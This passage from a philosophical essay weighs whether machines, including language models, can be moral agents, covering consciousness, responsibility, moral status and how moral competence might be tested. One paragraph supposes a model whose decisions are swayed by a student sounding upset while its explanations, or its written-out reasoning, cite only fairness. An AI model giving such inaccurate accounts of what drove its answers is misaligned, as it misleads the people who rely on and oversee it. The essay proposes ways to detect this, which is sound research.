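The argument concerns what responsibility would require. Levy himself doubts that anyone is morally responsible, because he thinks that luck undermines responsibility.

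Madva objects that step 2 assumes what Levy needs to prove. P. F. Strawson, whose work has shaped much of this debate, connected responsibility with emotions such as resentment and gratitude. If those emotions are partly feelings, then we can do things that zombies can't. A zombie might shout that it will never forgive you, but it wouldn't feel any resentment. Madva also finds it absurd to praise something wholeheartedly while certain that it can't feel anything in response, and doubts that a zombie could deserve such praise.

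It isn't clear that the target of praise or blame has to feel it. People blame the dead, who will never feel it. The dead could once feel, so a follower of Strawson can treat them differently from zombies, but the example still suggests that blaming someone isn't always an attempt to make him feel something. Semler makes a similar point about praise. If we praise people to make them happy, there is no point in praising the robot, but it may still be praiseworthy.

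Madva accepts that the two sides can't easily find common ground. Levy thinks feeling can't matter because a zombie could do everything without it, while Strawson's followers think a zombie couldn't do everything because feeling matters. Semler also admits that she won't convince people who base responsibility on emotion.

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes whether an agent's action was morally wrong from whether the agent is responsible for it, two questions that participants in this dispute tend to treat as one. Some agents may be able to act wrongly without being responsible. If so, a follower of Strawson could say that a robot was wrong to lie to a patient but that resenting the robot would make no sense.

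Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, discusses a simpler argument against requiring consciousness. People are good at recognising moral agents but don't know whether anyone else is conscious, so moral agency can't require consciousness. One objection is that we do know that other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. Another objection is that something can have requirements that people can't check. For centuries people recognised gold without knowing which atoms it was made of, and it doesn't follow that gold could have been made of different atoms. Restricting the argument to non-humans doesn't obviously answer this objection, and we also have much less practice at recognising moral agents among non-humans.

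### Two doctors

Suppose Semler (2025) is right and engineers one day build a moral agent that feels nothing. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler rejects Indifference, the view that it shouldn't then matter whether a person or the machine makes a moral decision. Indifference has some appeal, because if two human doctors are equally good at medicine and at moral decisions, we have no reason to prefer one of them. Preferring a human doctor to an equally good machine may look like mere prejudice in favour of our own species.

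Semler answers that some decisions call for more than moral agency. She says that, unlike us, a machine without experiences would have no moral status, meaning that nobody could wrong it, and would have at most the functional or behavioural equivalents of emotions. These differences matter in relationships and in some kinds of responsibility. A father who has to decide whether his daughter's treatment should continue may want to talk to a doctor who can feel sorry for him, even if a machine would give the same advice. This also suggests that Benvolio could reasonably mind discovering that Silas's kindness had always come with a private thrill, even if Silas had appreciated Benvolio's pain as a moral reason.

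Some would say that a machine without feelings could still have moral status. In *Consciousness and Morality*, Shepherd and Levy (2020) disagree with each other about how feeling bears on moral status. Levy thinks that a serious interest in staying alive depends on having plans and caring how one's life goes, and that access consciousness is enough for this. If he is right, destroying Semler's machine might wrong it.

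### Language models

Semler thinks a machine could be a moral agent in principle, but she argues in her thesis that existing systems are not. She considers large language models and systems that learn from rewards, and concludes that they can't act intentionally because they have no mental states. She also finds that they have only a minimal level of the moral competence they would need. She therefore thinks it is wrong to hand moral decisions over to them, even if their answers are accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour.

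She submitted the thesis in January 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. How much this affects her conclusion depends on what mental states are. On one theory she considers, having beliefs means showing the right patterns of behaviour, so a better model might qualify. On another, it requires the right internal representations, and better behaviour is only indirect evidence of those. Gudmunsen also thinks no machine is yet a moral agent, but for a different reason. Machines that respond to moral reasons have relied on their designers for their moral judgments, so they aren't autonomous enough to be responsible for what they do.

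Of the accounts of appreciation that Coetsee rejects, the discursive account looks the most favourable to a language model, since a model can explain its answers at length and apply the same explanation to a new case. But Dez's explanation counted as evidence only if fairness guided her decision. Suppose a college used a model to answer requests for extra credit. Researchers could give it thousands of pairs of emails that differed only in whether the student sounded upset, or only in whether another student had received the same chance. This would be hard to do with Dez, because she would remember the first email. If sounding upset changed the model's decisions while its explanations mentioned only fairness, the explanations would be unreliable. The same test applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since the written steps may leave out what changed the answer.

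Researchers can also look inside a model for a pattern that tracks moral reasons. While a model processes a story, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and some pattern in them might appear whenever a character suffers harm. But stories about harm often contain words like "blood" and "scream", so the pattern may only track the vocabulary. A better test would include a surgeon operating on a willing patient, and a man quietly reading his sister's diary. Even then, the model might represent the harm without using that information. Researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the model's decision changed too. Even if it did, the pattern might only be a very good version of Silas's detector.

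The same method could show whether anything in a model works like an emotion. If strengthening a pattern associated with distress made the model more likely to recommend calling an ambulance, the pattern would play a causal role, but so does Silas's itch. It would be more informative to find out which outcome the model works toward. If a user mentions that Benvolio is in pain and the model does whatever ends the talk of pain, including changing the subject, it resembles the itchy Silas. If it keeps returning to whether anyone has helped Benvolio, it behaves more like Juliet.

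The problems with testing moral competence in prisoners are worse with machines. The human writing used to train a model probably includes the cases of the restaurant, the pyjamas and the man on the footbridge, along with what people usually say about them. A perfect score might show only that the model can identify what people regard as wrong. Semler accepts that some existing systems use moral concepts accurately, but she doesn't think this shows that they possess those concepts in the way a moral agent must. New and difficult cases would be better evidence, as they are with people.

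Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has published a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. The constitution puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theorizing, so the company seems to be aiming for something more like Sliwa's Julie, who deals with people well but struggles to explain herself, than like Silas, who knows the whole of moral theory. This aim is sensible if people like Julie understand morality. But a description of what Anthropic wants isn't evidence that it has succeeded, and good practice by itself wouldn't show that Claude appreciates anything in Coetsee's sense.

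None of these tests could show whether a model feels called on to act, because a zombie would pass all of them. Asking the model wouldn't help much either. It learned to write from people who describe how other people's pain moves them, so it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. A denial of feelings might only reflect how its developers had trained it. Véliz thinks anyone who claims algorithms are sentient has to provide the evidence, and suspects that feeling requires a body like ours, perhaps even a biological one.

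Scientists face a related problem with patients who are awake after a brain injury but don't respond to anything. In a study that Shepherd and Levy describe, Owen and colleagues (2006) asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis and then visiting every room in her house. Her brain scans looked just like those of healthy people following the same instructions, and the researchers concluded that she was conscious. Levy has doubts about even this inference. A language model also follows instructions, but this is far weaker evidence of consciousness, because the patient, unlike the model, had a human brain and had been conscious before her injury.
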